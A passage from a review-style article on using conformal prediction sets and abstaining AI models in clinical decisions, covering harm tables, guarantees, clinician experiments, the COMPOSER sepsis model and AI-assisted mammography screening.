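The argument fails if the probabilities aren't calibrated. According to Hullman and colleagues, the number of labelled cases needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of diagnoses. Wang and Dobriban assume that coverage is the only reliable information available. If so, choosing from a set makes sense even for someone who only wants low expected harm, which is the better defence of sets.

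A clinic usually needs accurate probabilities only where an error would change the action. *Decision calibration*, which Kiyani and colleagues used for the competing policy, corrects the probabilities for that purpose. Even this limited calibration can be difficult. For example, the GP's treatment threshold for melanoma is 5%, because a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy. If the model gives a probability of 4% when the true one is 8%, the GP skips the biopsy. Counting a needless biopsy as 1, the expected harm of skipping it is 1.52, compared with 0.92 for doing it. A check on 100 such patients would find about eight melanomas where the GP expected four, but chance alone could easily produce that difference.

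Conformal prediction doesn't solve her problem here. The coverage guarantee behind a set that leaves out melanoma holds on average across patients, so it is even less informative about this lesion than a slightly wrong probability.

Hullman and colleagues point out that if the doctor knows nothing the model doesn't, automating the decision should give the best results, and the doctor is there mainly for reasons such as liability. But she may know more. For example, a patient may tell her that the mole has doubled in size since the spring. The model's probability is then no longer the right one for her decision, however well calibrated it is.

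A GP can update a probability with what the patient tells her. Suppose rapid growth is five times as common with melanoma as with moles. The model's 4% corresponds to odds of 1 to 24, which become 5 to 24, or about 17%. This calculation is valid only if the photograph doesn't already reflect the growth, and few GPs would do it in their heads. She can't do it at all with a prediction set, and the coverage guarantee doesn't account for what the patient said either.

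Evidence from the same collection of X-rays suggests that the choice between sets and probabilities can matter less than the quality of the model. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (Li and Yu, 2026) used a different network with the same table of harms. Minimising expected harm left 4.46% of ill patients without action, and RAC left 5.10%, with almost identical average losses of 0.391 and 0.389. These percentages cover all three abnormal categories and α was 0.05, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier 60% and 10%. The two approaches had little room to differ, because RAC's sets averaged only 1.02 labels, which means nearly every patient was given a single diagnosis.

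A clinic that has agreed on how serious each kind of error is, and has checked that its predicted probabilities are accurate near the treatment threshold, has little reason to replace those probabilities with a prediction set. A set is more useful when a doctor is still deciding which tests to order and needs to know which diseases to look for, at least if she interprets it as its designers intend.

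### Limiting serious errors directly

A policy can have good coverage and a low average loss and still send too many people with cancer home. In Li and Yu's method, developers name the severe diagnoses and the harmful actions in advance, then limit the share of severely ill patients who get a harmful action. For the chest X-rays, the three abnormal categories count as severe, and taking no action counts as harmful.

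Their method extends ROCP. For each set it could return, the software works out the action that Wang and Dobriban's rule would choose, and then picks the set that minimises

worst-case expected harm − β × probability covered + γ × probability of severe disease,

where the last term applies only if the set's action is harmful. A larger γ pushes the software away from "no action" when severe disease is likely. Combining different values of β and γ gave 2,394 candidate policies for the X-rays. Li and Yu built these on a third of the calibration cases, checked coverage on another third and counted the harmful actions on the rest.

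Averaged over ten splits of the calibration cases, the share of ill patients left without action fell from 4.68% with ROCP to 0.54%, but average loss tripled from 0.391 to 1.181. About 52% of the patients in this collection are ill, so roughly two fewer ill patients per 100 patients go without action. Total loss for the same 100 patients rises by 79, which equals the loss from about 13 needless tests on healthy people.

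By the study's own table, the new policy does more harm than the old one. The two would be equal only if leaving an illness without action did harm of about 46, but the table gives 9 or 10. A hospital that accepts the table should therefore keep the old policy. The limit on serious errors is useful partly because it shows when a hospital's preference between policies conflicts with the harm values in its table.

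The method did less well against simpler methods on two other datasets. On skin lesions, where routine follow-up for melanoma or squamous cell carcinoma counts as harmful, it made this error for 0.66% of the cancers and had an average loss of 1.530. A policy that always took a safe action made no such errors and had a lower average loss of 1.249. On photographs of diabetic eye disease, no method took a harmful action, and the always-safe policy again had the lower loss, 1.415 against 1.705.

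#### What the calibration cases could support

Li and Yu *certify* a policy only if it passes the exact binomial bound for both coverage and harmful actions. If no policy passes, they report the observed results without a guarantee. They can also certify a policy as a whole while declining to certify a claim about a particular disease.

Testing many policies makes certification much harder. With 2,394 candidates and five tests for each, the X-ray study had to allow for almost 12,000 chances of a lucky result. Its chosen policy made two errors among 366 ill patients, which gave an error bound of 4.69%, low enough to certify a limit of 5% but not 1%. For the 1% limit, Li and Yu would have needed 1,233 ill patients without a single error, compared with 299 for a single test at the usual confidence level. Cutting the list to one candidate with five tests reduced the requirement to 459, still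 more than the 366 they had, and the remaining candidate made four errors instead of two.

For skin lesions, the policy was certified at the 5% limit overall and for melanoma, which had 302 cases, but not for squamous cell carcinoma. None of the 42 people with that cancer got a harmful action, yet the upper bound on the rate of harmful actions was 21.6%. The number of tests only partly explains this, because even a single test would have given a bound of 6.9% and would have needed 59 cases without a harmful action to get below 5%. The certified policy had γ set to zero, so it passed without using the harm penalty, but its average loss was higher than that of the policy chosen for the 1% limit.

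#### When referral is cheap

In another experiment on the X-rays, Li and Yu added referral to a human as a fifth action and tested different values for its fixed harm. They assumed that a referral never leads to a harmful action.

| Harm of a referral | Patients referred | Average loss | Ill patients left without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral available | – | 1.080 | 0.50% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0.300 | 0% |
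| 0.5 | 56% | 0.326 | 0% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 0.284 | 0.36% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 0.399 | 0.14% |

When a referral counts as a loss of 0.3, the software refers everyone. This is expected, because even the best policies without referral had an average loss of about 0.39. Li and Yu also report the referral rate, because the loss figure alone would make this look like a great success even though a radiology department's workload wouldn't have changed.

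### A guarantee for each action

A coverage guarantee that holds on average over all patients can hide one very unreliable recommendation. Suppose a hospital uses sets with 95% coverage for 1,000 patients and quarantines 100 of them. If the sets miss the true diagnosis for 40 of those 100 patients and for only 10 of the other 900, overall coverage is still 95%, but 40% of the quarantined patients are in isolation because of a set that excluded their true diagnosis.

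*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires coverage of at least 1 − α among the patients who get each action. If a patient's set contains the true diagnosis, the harm is no worse than the limit stated for that patient. The stated limits therefore hold for at least 1 − α of the patients given each action, such as quarantine.

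Calculating a separate threshold for each action is harder than calculating one for each sex, because changing a threshold changes the sets, which changes the actions and therefore who belongs to each group. Zhu and colleagues give each action its own weight on coverage and calculate all the weights together. They add the new patient to the calibration cases with each possible diagnosis in turn, as full conformal methods do, and keep the diagnoses that fit. They prove that the coverage guarantee holds for every action if the cases are exchangeable.

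Coverage for an action could also be needlessly high. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the cases are independent and no scores tie, it exceeds the target by at most

number of actions / ((n + 1) × share of patients who get the action).

The X-ray experiment used four actions and about 2,100 calibration images, and the software recommended quarantine for 2.72% of test images. With these numbers, the formula allows coverage for quarantine to exceed the target by about 7 percentage points. Since the target was 95%, coverage could have been as high as 100%. The sets can therefore be very cautious for rare actions.

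At α = 0.05, the new method was the only one tested that met the target for every action. It also made fewer critical errors than RAC, but its guaranteed minimum utility was slightly lower. RAC and the other methods never recommended quarantine, although the dataset includes thousands of patients with COVID-19.

With this table, the max-min rule recommends quarantine only when the set is "COVID-19" alone. RAC never recommended quarantine, so it never produced that set. The policy based on expected utility never recommended it either, so the calibrated model never put the probability of COVID-19 above 75%, the threshold for quarantine. RAC's sets averaged 3.25 of the four possible labels, and the new method's averaged 3.37. In Li and Yu's study, which used their own network, RAC's sets averaged 1.02. The guarantee for each action held under difficult conditions, but a hospital would do better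 to replace the network first.

The method also works only with a fixed list of actions, so it can't choose a drug dose on a continuous scale unless the scale is first divided into steps. The policy derived from its target sets meets the guarantee but may not be the best policy that does. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an action that is excellent for a few easy cases and poor for everyone else. The need to cover the borderline cases can make the software return to a safe default.

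This guarantee also concerns a different error rate from Li and Yu's. A hospital needs a guarantee for the action if it wants to know what share of the patients it sends home are ill, and a limit for the disease if it wants to know what share of its ill patients it sends home. In the earlier example, where 40 of the 800 people released were ill, these shares were 5% and 80%.

### Who sets the costs?

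The simple harm limit only requires a hospital to decide whether each action would be acceptable under each diagnosis. All the other methods need a full table of harms, and the tables behind the published results are weakly justified. Kiyani and colleagues built theirs with the help of AI and say that others could substitute their own. Wang and Dobriban then reused that table, as did Zhu and colleagues.

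Li and Yu had five clinicians specify the harms: two dermatologists, two ophthalmologists and, for the chest X-rays, one respiratory doctor. But each of the 16 entries in the respiratory doctor's table equals 10 minus the corresponding utility in the AI-assisted table. The doctor may have reviewed that table and agreed with it, but it is hard to count this as an independent judgement, particularly since the harm listed for a needless test is more than half the harm listed for ignoring pneumonia. Li and Yu took their main limit of 1% partly from work on how much risk doctors accept when they send home people with chest pain, a different decision about a different disease. No patients helped set the numbers, and Li and Yu acknowledge that nobody has validated the harms as clinical utilities.

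Some methods depend heavily on the exact values assigned to harms. When Li and Yu repeated the X-ray study with half the harm for leaving an illness without action, no candidate policy met the 1% limit in any of the ten divisions of the data, even on the observed error rates. The fallback policies left 3.05% of ill patients without action. Doubling the harm made almost no difference. By contrast, the max-min rule's recommendations stayed the same for every set when Wang and Dobriban multiplied the main harms by ten. This may reassure a hospital that can't agree on exact values, but it also means that the recommendations can't change to reflect an agreement that a missed illness is a catastrophe.

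Hullman and colleagues call for better ways to elicit such preferences, which most of the research takes as given. Kiyani and colleagues suggest methods that would need only a ranking of actions, but leave them to future work. Until such methods exist, break-even points may be easier to agree on than a whole table. Doctors and patients might never agree on how bad a missed illness is on a scale where a needless test counts as 6, but they could probably say whether it is more or less than 20 times as bad as that test. For a patient whose set is "normal", with α at 0.05, Wang and Dobriban's rule requires only this comparison.

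## What clinicians do with a prediction set

The max-min rule specifies what a doctor should do with a prediction set, but few doctors will have heard of it. A GP who sees "mole or melanoma" on the screen will combine it somehow with what she already thinks. Hullman and colleagues describe several ways she might do this, which can lead to different decisions about the same patient.

### Four readings of one list

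Suppose a woman shows her GP a brown patch on her shoulder. Before looking at the screen, the GP gives seborrhoeic keratosis a probability of 50%, a mole 49% and melanoma 1%. The software, which has 90% coverage, lists "mole, melanoma". Under the earlier harm values (19 for a missed melanoma, 1 for a needless biopsy and 0.5 for a referral), the GP should reassure the woman if the probability of melanoma is below 2.6% and refer her if it is between 2.6% and 50%.

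| How the GP uses the list | What she concludes | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Checks her own diagnosis | The list omits keratosis, so she may be wrong | Asks a colleague to look at the patch |
| Limits the options | Only mole and melanoma remain, at 49 to 1, so the risk of melanoma is 2% | Reassures the woman |
| Tries to rule out melanoma | The list includes it, so she can't | Refers the woman to a dermatologist |
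| Treats the diagnoses on the list as equally likely | The risk of melanoma is 50% | Takes a biopsy |

(In the last row, biopsy and referral have the same expected harm, and the GP chooses the one that saves the woman a wait.)

Checking a diagnosis against the list can be dangerous when the list includes that diagnosis. If the software had listed "keratosis, melanoma", the GP would have found her own diagnosis there and might have sent the woman home, even though the list also included a cancer.

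The 2% in the second row is too low if the model is any good. Such a model includes melanoma in the set when the photograph looks like melanoma, so its inclusion is evidence of melanoma. A GP who only crosses off keratosis ignores that evidence. The clinic's records would give her a better figure. If 100 earlier patients got exactly this set and 20 of them had melanoma, the risk for someone with this set is about 20%, which calls for a referral. Hullman and colleagues show that using such frequencies is the best anyone can do if they see only the set. They also warn that the estimates become unreliable as the number of labels grows. Four diagnoses can form 16 different sets and seven can form 128, so the same records may contain few patients for each set.

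The GP would still have to combine the 20% with her own impression, which comes partly from the same lesion. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave too little weight to AI predictions and treated them as independent of their own information. As a result, the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The experiment did not use prediction sets, but a GP who looks at the lesion and then at a list based on its photograph could make the same mistakes.

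The third reading comes from interviews with four clinicians in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (Lu, Lemay and colleagues, 2021). One example is stroke care, where doctors use a CT scan to rule out bleeding before they give a clot-dissolving drug, because the drug would make a bleed worse. Another is the emergency department, where a doctor with 20 patients might discharge the three whom an algorithm rates as very unlikely to have any abnormality. In both cases the doctor acts because a diagnosis is absent from the list, so the relevant figure is class-conditional coverage, the share of patients with a given diagnosis whose list includes it. Even if that is 90% for bleeding, one bleeding patient in ten gets a list that omits bleeding and makes the drug seem safe.

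Lu and colleagues also tested these uses on photographs of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. To score ruling out, they used only the harmless conditions and measured how often the set contained none of the 11. This shows how many patients with harmless conditions a doctor could reassure. The malignant cases, which they scored separately, show how many cancers she would miss.

### Cardiologists reading ECGs

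*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of prediction sets with doctors. In the study, one group of cardiologists received a single suggested diagnosis for each ECG and another received a set of possible diagnoses, with 62 cardiologists in total. The study also tested the effect of adding a written explanation of the advice.

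The cardiologists with sets were more accurate than those with single answers, especially on complex cases and when they had less than ten years' experience. Folgado and colleagues report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. It was 0.53 for complex cases and 0.67 for the less experienced cardiologists. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.53 means the average cardiologist with sets did better than about 70% of those with single answers. Explanations that fitted the case improved accuracy further, with a *d* of 0.62.

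These are medium-sized effects, but 62 people is a small sample. If the groups were equal and each cardiologist contributed one average score, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of 0.53 would run from about 0.02 to 1.04. The estimate for the less experienced cardiologists is probably even less certain because it is based on fewer people.

The study was also a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which researchers simulate the software's advice, so it tests whether doctors can use advice given as a set, not whether a working conformal system would help them. A real system would sometimes return every possible diagnosis, or a single diagnosis that is wrong. Some of the benefit may also come from the content of the advice rather than its format, because a set can include the right diagnosis when a single answer would be wrong.

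Less experienced doctors may not always gain the most from seeing alternatives. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues tested a protocol that presents contrasting explanations and leaves the user to judge between them. It improved accuracy on complex cases among experienced users (p = 0.045) but helped less experienced users less, perhaps because it gave them too much to process. That p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the two studies may not conflict.

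### Conformal sets against lists of three

A set might help by offering alternatives, and its length might also help by showing how unsure the model is. To separate these effects, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024) compared conformal sets with lists that always contained the model's three most likely labels. They chose α so that both had about the same coverage, and they preregistered their main analysis.

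The 450 participants in the main experiment were members of the public. Each did one of three tasks with conformal sets, lists of three labels or no help, and there were 50 people in each combination. Those with lists also knew the coverage, but not the model's ranking of the labels. The last two columns give the improvement in accuracy as Cohen's *d*.

| Task | Model's top answer correct | Average labels in a conformal set | Sets compared with lists of three | Sets compared with no help |
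|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects photographed from odd angles | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions in Reddit comments | 67.2% | 2.49 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Types of name in Wikipedia sentences | 91.1% | 1.82 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

People did better with conformal sets than with lists of three on all three tasks, and these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The sets did not reliably save time, as people who had them were clearly faster only at classifying names. On the emotion task, people without help had the shortest average time, though the difference could be due to chance.

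Much of the benefit seems to come from singletons. When Cresswell and colleagues repeated the emotion task with less well-tuned sets, which averaged 2.77 labels, people's accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They did about as well as before on sets of the same size, but they saw fewer singletons. This favours methods that produce more singletons, provided the singletons are correct.

The emotion task also shows that people can often choose wrongly even when coverage is high. The sets contained the right label for 91.8% of the test comments, but people with sets chose it only 59.1% of the time. If the comments they saw were typical of the test set, the right label was on the screen for at least about 80% of their mistakes. The model's top answer was right more often than the people it was helping, both on this task and on the one with names. On the object task, all three groups beat the model,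 even though they saw each photograph for only 0.22 seconds.

In the object task, the model was poor at recognising bandages, batteries and a few other objects. For these, people with prediction sets tended to do worse than people without help, which the average results did not show. The clinical equivalent would be a disease that the model often misses, where a doctor might do better on her own.

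### Unfamiliar images and very long sets

*Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger online experiment, with 600 people and 1,000 possible labels. Each participant labelled 16 images, either unaided or with the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a conformal set. Participants saw the model's probabilities with the top answers but not with the sets. The researchers added heavy blur, snow or frost to some images to make them unlike the calibration data. They also divided the images by how difficult they were for the model and by whether its sets were relatively short or long.

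| Images | Average labels in the set | Accuracy with top answer | With top ten | With conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

The extra labels hindered people on easy images. The model's top answer was right for all the easy images in the experiment, so people with sets had to search for an answer that the others saw at once. Shorter sets helped on hard images. But when a hard, normal image had a longer set of about 50 labels, accuracy with sets dropped from 74% to 53%.

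In the last row, people who had no help got 52% of the images right, so the sets were about as good as no help and the top answers were worse. The top ten contained the right label for only 20% of these images, compared with 90% for the sets, so this comparison is less even than the one by Cresswell and colleagues. In the third row, where people without help got 24% right, the sets did make a real difference.

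Participants described some of the strategies in the GP's table. Of the 150 people shown sets, about 39% said they looked at the predictions first and then judged them, while 23% formed their own idea and then checked whether the set agreed. Another 10% used the set only when they could not recognise the image. Sets could also help indirectly, since on the hardest altered images people with longer sets chose labels slightly closer in meaning to the right one, even when they answered wrongly. Hullman and colleagues suggest that people may give some credence to labels that resemble those in the set, as a doctor might think of a related disease that the list leaves out.

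### When the doctor must choose from the set

In both experiments people were free to choose a label outside the set. Straitouri, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Expert Predictions with Conformal Prediction*, propose removing that freedom, so that the expert doesn't have to work out when to trust the software. The expert's accuracy is then

coverage × chance of choosing correctly when the set contains the true label.

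A lower α raises coverage, but it also lengthens the sets, which tends to make it harder for clinicians to choose the correct diagnosis from them. Suppose a dermatologist is right for 72% of patients on her own. With 98% coverage, she might choose correctly from 75% of the sets that contain the correct diagnosis, which makes her right for 73.5% of patients. With 90% coverage and shorter sets, she might choose correctly from 88% of the sets that contain it and be right for 79.2% of patients. With 75% coverage, those figures might be 95% and 71.3%, which is slightly worse than her accuracy without the software.

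To find the best α, Straitouri and colleagues use an expert's past mistakes to estimate how likely she is to choose correctly from a prediction set. They assume that her relative preferences stay the same when the list is shorter. Suppose that when a patient has melanoma, a dermatologist says melanoma 60% of the time, mole 30%, keratosis 8% and basal cell carcinoma 2%. If the set contained only melanoma and mole, she would choose correctly with a probability of 60/(60 + 30), or 67%. If it contained only melanoma and keratosis, the probability would be 60/(60 + 8), or 88%. A set therefore helps most when it removes the wrong diagnosis she is most likely to choose, and the shortest set is not always the most helpful.

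If the true diagnosis is outside the set, an error is certain. Even a dermatologist who recognises a melanoma cannot enter that diagnosis if the set omits it. The method counts all errors equally, so it gives no extra protection to patients with melanoma. Straitouri and colleagues accept that experts should be able to switch the system off in extreme circumstances, but a dermatologist who disagrees with a set would also need that option in an ordinary clinic.

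Their results suggest that the system would cut an expert's errors by about 80%, but these are simulations and depend on the assumption about preferences. Hullman and colleagues cite a follow-up by Straitouri and Rodriguez in which real people labelling images were more accurate when they had to choose from the set. Being free to answer outside the set may also be less valuable than it seems. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 90% of participants with sets took all their answers for normal images from the set. In Cresswell and colleagues' experiment, 92% to 99% of answers came from the set, depending on the task.

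*Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) extends the design to a panel. The software selects experts for each image and excludes anyone whose first answer is not in the prediction set. This improved accuracy in simulations using recorded human labels for everyday images. On a medical panel, it would exclude a doctor who had noticed what the model missed, even if no one else had.

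### Other experiments with clinicians

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Three groups got advice from GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, and a fourth had no AI help. The first group saw a single diagnosis, the second a ranked list of five with a short comment on each, and the third one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The lists resembled prediction sets but were not conformal, because their length was fixed and nobody had calibrated them.

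| Advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI help | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | +5.0 points | −1.8 to +11.8 |
| List of five | +2.5 points | −4.0 to +9.0 |
| Diagnosis with reasoning | +12.2 points | +5.3 to +19.2 |

The radiologists with lists also followed bad advice more often. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, they gave it as their own answer in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was right. In the group with single diagnoses, the range was 25% to 31%. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may look like a complete list and discourage doctors from considering others.

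The groups got advice of different quality, so this doesn't show that lists are a worse format. GPT-4's top diagnosis was right for 65% of cases in the lists, 75% as a single answer and 80% with reasoning. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, the radiologists with lists scored 95.8% and those with reasoning 94.0%. The warning about wrong diagnoses at the top of a list is still useful to screen designers, who could show a conformal set without ranking the diagnoses.

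*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention with 259 clinicians. They were asked to diagnose and treat patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of these. Some clinicians saw all the model's predictions. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of a selected group of mostly wrong predictions. For the diagnoses those predictions covered, clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw the predictions and 64% when they saw the message.

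Hiding the predictions therefore restored most of the lost accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. Clinicians who saw the message missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than with no AI, but gave fewer treatments to patients who didn't need them. Perhaps they took the missing prediction as a sign that the disease was unlikely. The order of the cases may also have contributed, because every clinician did the three cases without AI first. If clinicians do interpret a missing prediction this way, leaving a disease out of a prediction set could have a stronger effect, because they know the omission is deliberate. None of the experiments with prediction sets has tested this.

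### Tests, referrals and harm

Almost all of this evidence concerns whether people chose the right label. Jabbour and colleagues also recorded treatment choices, but for past patients, so the choices could not affect their care. Spitzer and colleagues say that they did not assess harm from wrong decisions. None of the prediction-set studies reports how many extra scans, biopsies or referrals the larger sets led to, how long patients waited as a result, or whether doctors began to ignore the sets after some months.

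Accuracy is not a substitute for measuring these outcomes, because it ignores how harmful each error is. Suppose 50 of a GP practice's 1,000 patients with skin lesions have melanoma. When the GPs see single answers, they refer 40 patients with melanoma and 60 without. When they see prediction sets, they refer 45 with melanoma and 260 without. By the harms used earlier, finding five more melanomas prevents a harm of 95, but the 205 extra referrals add 102.5. The sets would therefore do slightly more harm than good, and researchers would miss this if they only asked the GPs to name the lesion.

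## Abstaining systems in hospitals and screening programmes

Researchers have followed two abstaining systems from design into routine care. One predicts sepsis, an extreme response to infection that damages the organs, and the other reads mammograms. The sepsis model abstains when a patient's record is unlike those it was trained on, and the mammography model abstains when its score is in the middle range.

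### COMPOSER and its two conformal sets

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis 4 to 48 hours before doctors suspect it. Every hour, it takes vital signs, blood results and other routine data from the patient's record. Before giving a risk score, it checks whether the record resembles those used in training.

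For this check, the developers stored two collections of training examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. They call these collections *conformal sets*, but they are not prediction sets. The software measures how poorly the new record fits each collection and computes a p-value for each, the share of its examples that fit at least as poorly. If both p-values are 0.05 or less, the software labels the hour *indeterminate* and makes no prediction. Otherwise, a separate part of the network calculates the risk of sepsis.

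An ordinary conformal method would turn the same two p-values into a prediction set containing "sepsis", "no sepsis", both or neither. COMPOSER abstains only when the set would be empty, so its abstentions are novelty rejections, made when a patient's record fits neither collection. In a borderline case, where ambiguous findings make the record fit both collections, a conformal method would list both answers, but COMPOSER gives the usual risk score.

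The 5% cut-off lacks the usual guarantee. If the stored examples were exchangeable with new records, at most about 5% of septic hours (those shortly before sepsis began) would be indeterminate. The actual share ranged from 6.5% to 13.9% across patient groups. The developers had picked the stored examples from the training data, using whichever limits on missing values and prediction error worked best, so it isn't surprising that new records fitted less well.

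### The 2021 validation

Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on past records from intensive care units and emergency departments in two American health systems. The whole dataset covered 515,720 patients. Of more than six million hourly windows, about 20% of the non-septic and 8% of the septic windows were indeterminate. For a median of 1.1% of patients with sepsis, every septic hour was indeterminate, so the software could not warn about them.

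COMPOSER produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than baseline models. In intensive care at the second health system, it produced 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about 0.9 false alarms an hour instead of about six.

Abstention probably accounts for only part of this reduction. At most 28% of non-septic hours in intensive care were indeterminate, so abstaining would remove 85% of the false alarms only if they were heavily concentrated in those hours. Unlike the simpler network, COMPOSER also gives measurements less weight the older they are.

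The share of alarms that were correct is also puzzling, at 24.3% for COMPOSER and 23.0% for the simpler network. With 85% fewer false alarms, the two shares could be this close only if correct alarms had also fallen by about 84%. The figures may therefore come from different ways of counting.

The size of the benefit also depended on the department. In intensive care, COMPOSER gave 78% fewer false alarms than a commercial sepsis alert from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. In the same hospital's emergency department, the two had almost the same false-alarm rates (0.047 and 0.050 per patient-hour), although COMPOSER's alarms came earlier.

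### Deaths from sepsis before and after COMPOSER

UC San Diego Health switched on the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's score was above the threshold, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 5,065 patients with sepsis from before that date and 1,152 from the five months after it. In the later period, 9.5% died in hospital. A statistical model of the earlier trend predicted that 11.4% would have died without the software. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) amounts to about 22 fewer deaths than predicted.

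Mortality before the change was 10.3%, so it fell by only 0.8 points. The rest of the estimated effect depends on the prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. Such a rise is plausible, since the later period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter, but nobody can check it. Both departments started using the software at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals.

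Even if COMPOSER caused the whole fall, the study can't show that abstention contributed to it. The departments received a package of predictions, abstentions, nurse alerts, training and regular feedback, and no group received the same package without abstentions. The study also included only patients who had sepsis, whereas the main purpose of abstaining is to prevent false alarms about patients who don't. Boussina and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

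Abstention may have helped indirectly by keeping alerts rare enough for nurses to take them seriously. Nurses received an average of only 1.65 alerts each per month, and they responded to more than half by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. But a higher alarm threshold would also have made alerts rarer, although the system would then have missed more cases of sepsis.

### Decision referral in mammography

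In the German breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed *decision referral*, in which the AI classifies mammograms when its confidence is high and a radiologist reads the rest.

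The AI gives each mammogram a score between 0 and 1. Below a lower threshold, it classifies the mammogram as normal. Above an upper threshold, a *safety net* marks it as suspicious. Between the two, the AI abstains. Leibig and colleagues simulated this with past mammograms, 2,793 with cancer and 80,058 without, from two screening sites whose data had not been used to develop the AI.

| Who decides | Sensitivity (cancers flagged) | Specificity (healthy women cleared) | Correctly triaged as normal by AI |
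|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, most automation | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, most cautious | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone did worse than the average radiologist, but referral in its main setting did better than the radiologist, with sensitivity higher by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. Referral could do better because the AI's mistakes were concentrated among mammograms with middling scores, which the radiologist decided instead. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, referral flags one or two more cancers and sends about 100 fewer healthy women to the consensus conference. The last two rows of the table show that a programme can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the thresholds.

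The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI result and read the referred mammograms exactly as they had originally. It counted only cancers that the screening programme had found, so it couldn't show how the AI would perform on cancers that both radiologists had missed. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

### PRAIM: the same idea in daily use

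The PRAIM study tested Vara's software at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues analysed data from 461,818 women in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025). At least one radiologist used the AI for 260,739 of these women.

Unlike in the simulation, radiologists read every mammogram. The software labelled 59.4% of those in the AI group as normal. If a radiologist was about to clear a mammogram that the software had rated highly suspicious, it showed a warning and marked the suspicious area. The remaining 39% had neither a label nor a warning.

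After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance. More than half of the additional cancers were *ductal carcinoma in situ*, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm, so finding them does not always benefit the patient.

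The adjustment matters because the study did not assign women to the groups at random. Radiologists chose which software to use for each mammogram, and they could see the "normal" labels before choosing. Some used the AI software to read mammograms labelled normal, then switched to another program that had better tools for examining suspicious images. Without adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 per 1,000 without it.

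Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for which radiologists read the mammogram and whether the AI had labelled it normal. The result held up in several checks, including one with a sham intervention, which correctly showed almost no effect. Some bias could remain among the mammograms not labelled normal. The AI rated 3.7% of these as highly suspicious in the AI group and 3.3% in the control group, so the AI group may have started with slightly more visible cancers.

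The system's clearest results come from its safety net. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, and 204 of the women whose warnings were accepted had cancer. Only longer follow-up will show whether the rejected warnings included missed cancers.

The "normal" label was wrong for at least 20 of the 154,891 women in the AI group who received it, and radiologists found their cancers anyway. There may have been others, because radiologists spent less time on these mammograms and may have missed some cancers. In a calculation that assumed nobody read the mammograms labelled normal, the detection rate was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, with 15.0% fewer recalls, but the calculation can't include cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

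### Trials that gave the AI more to do

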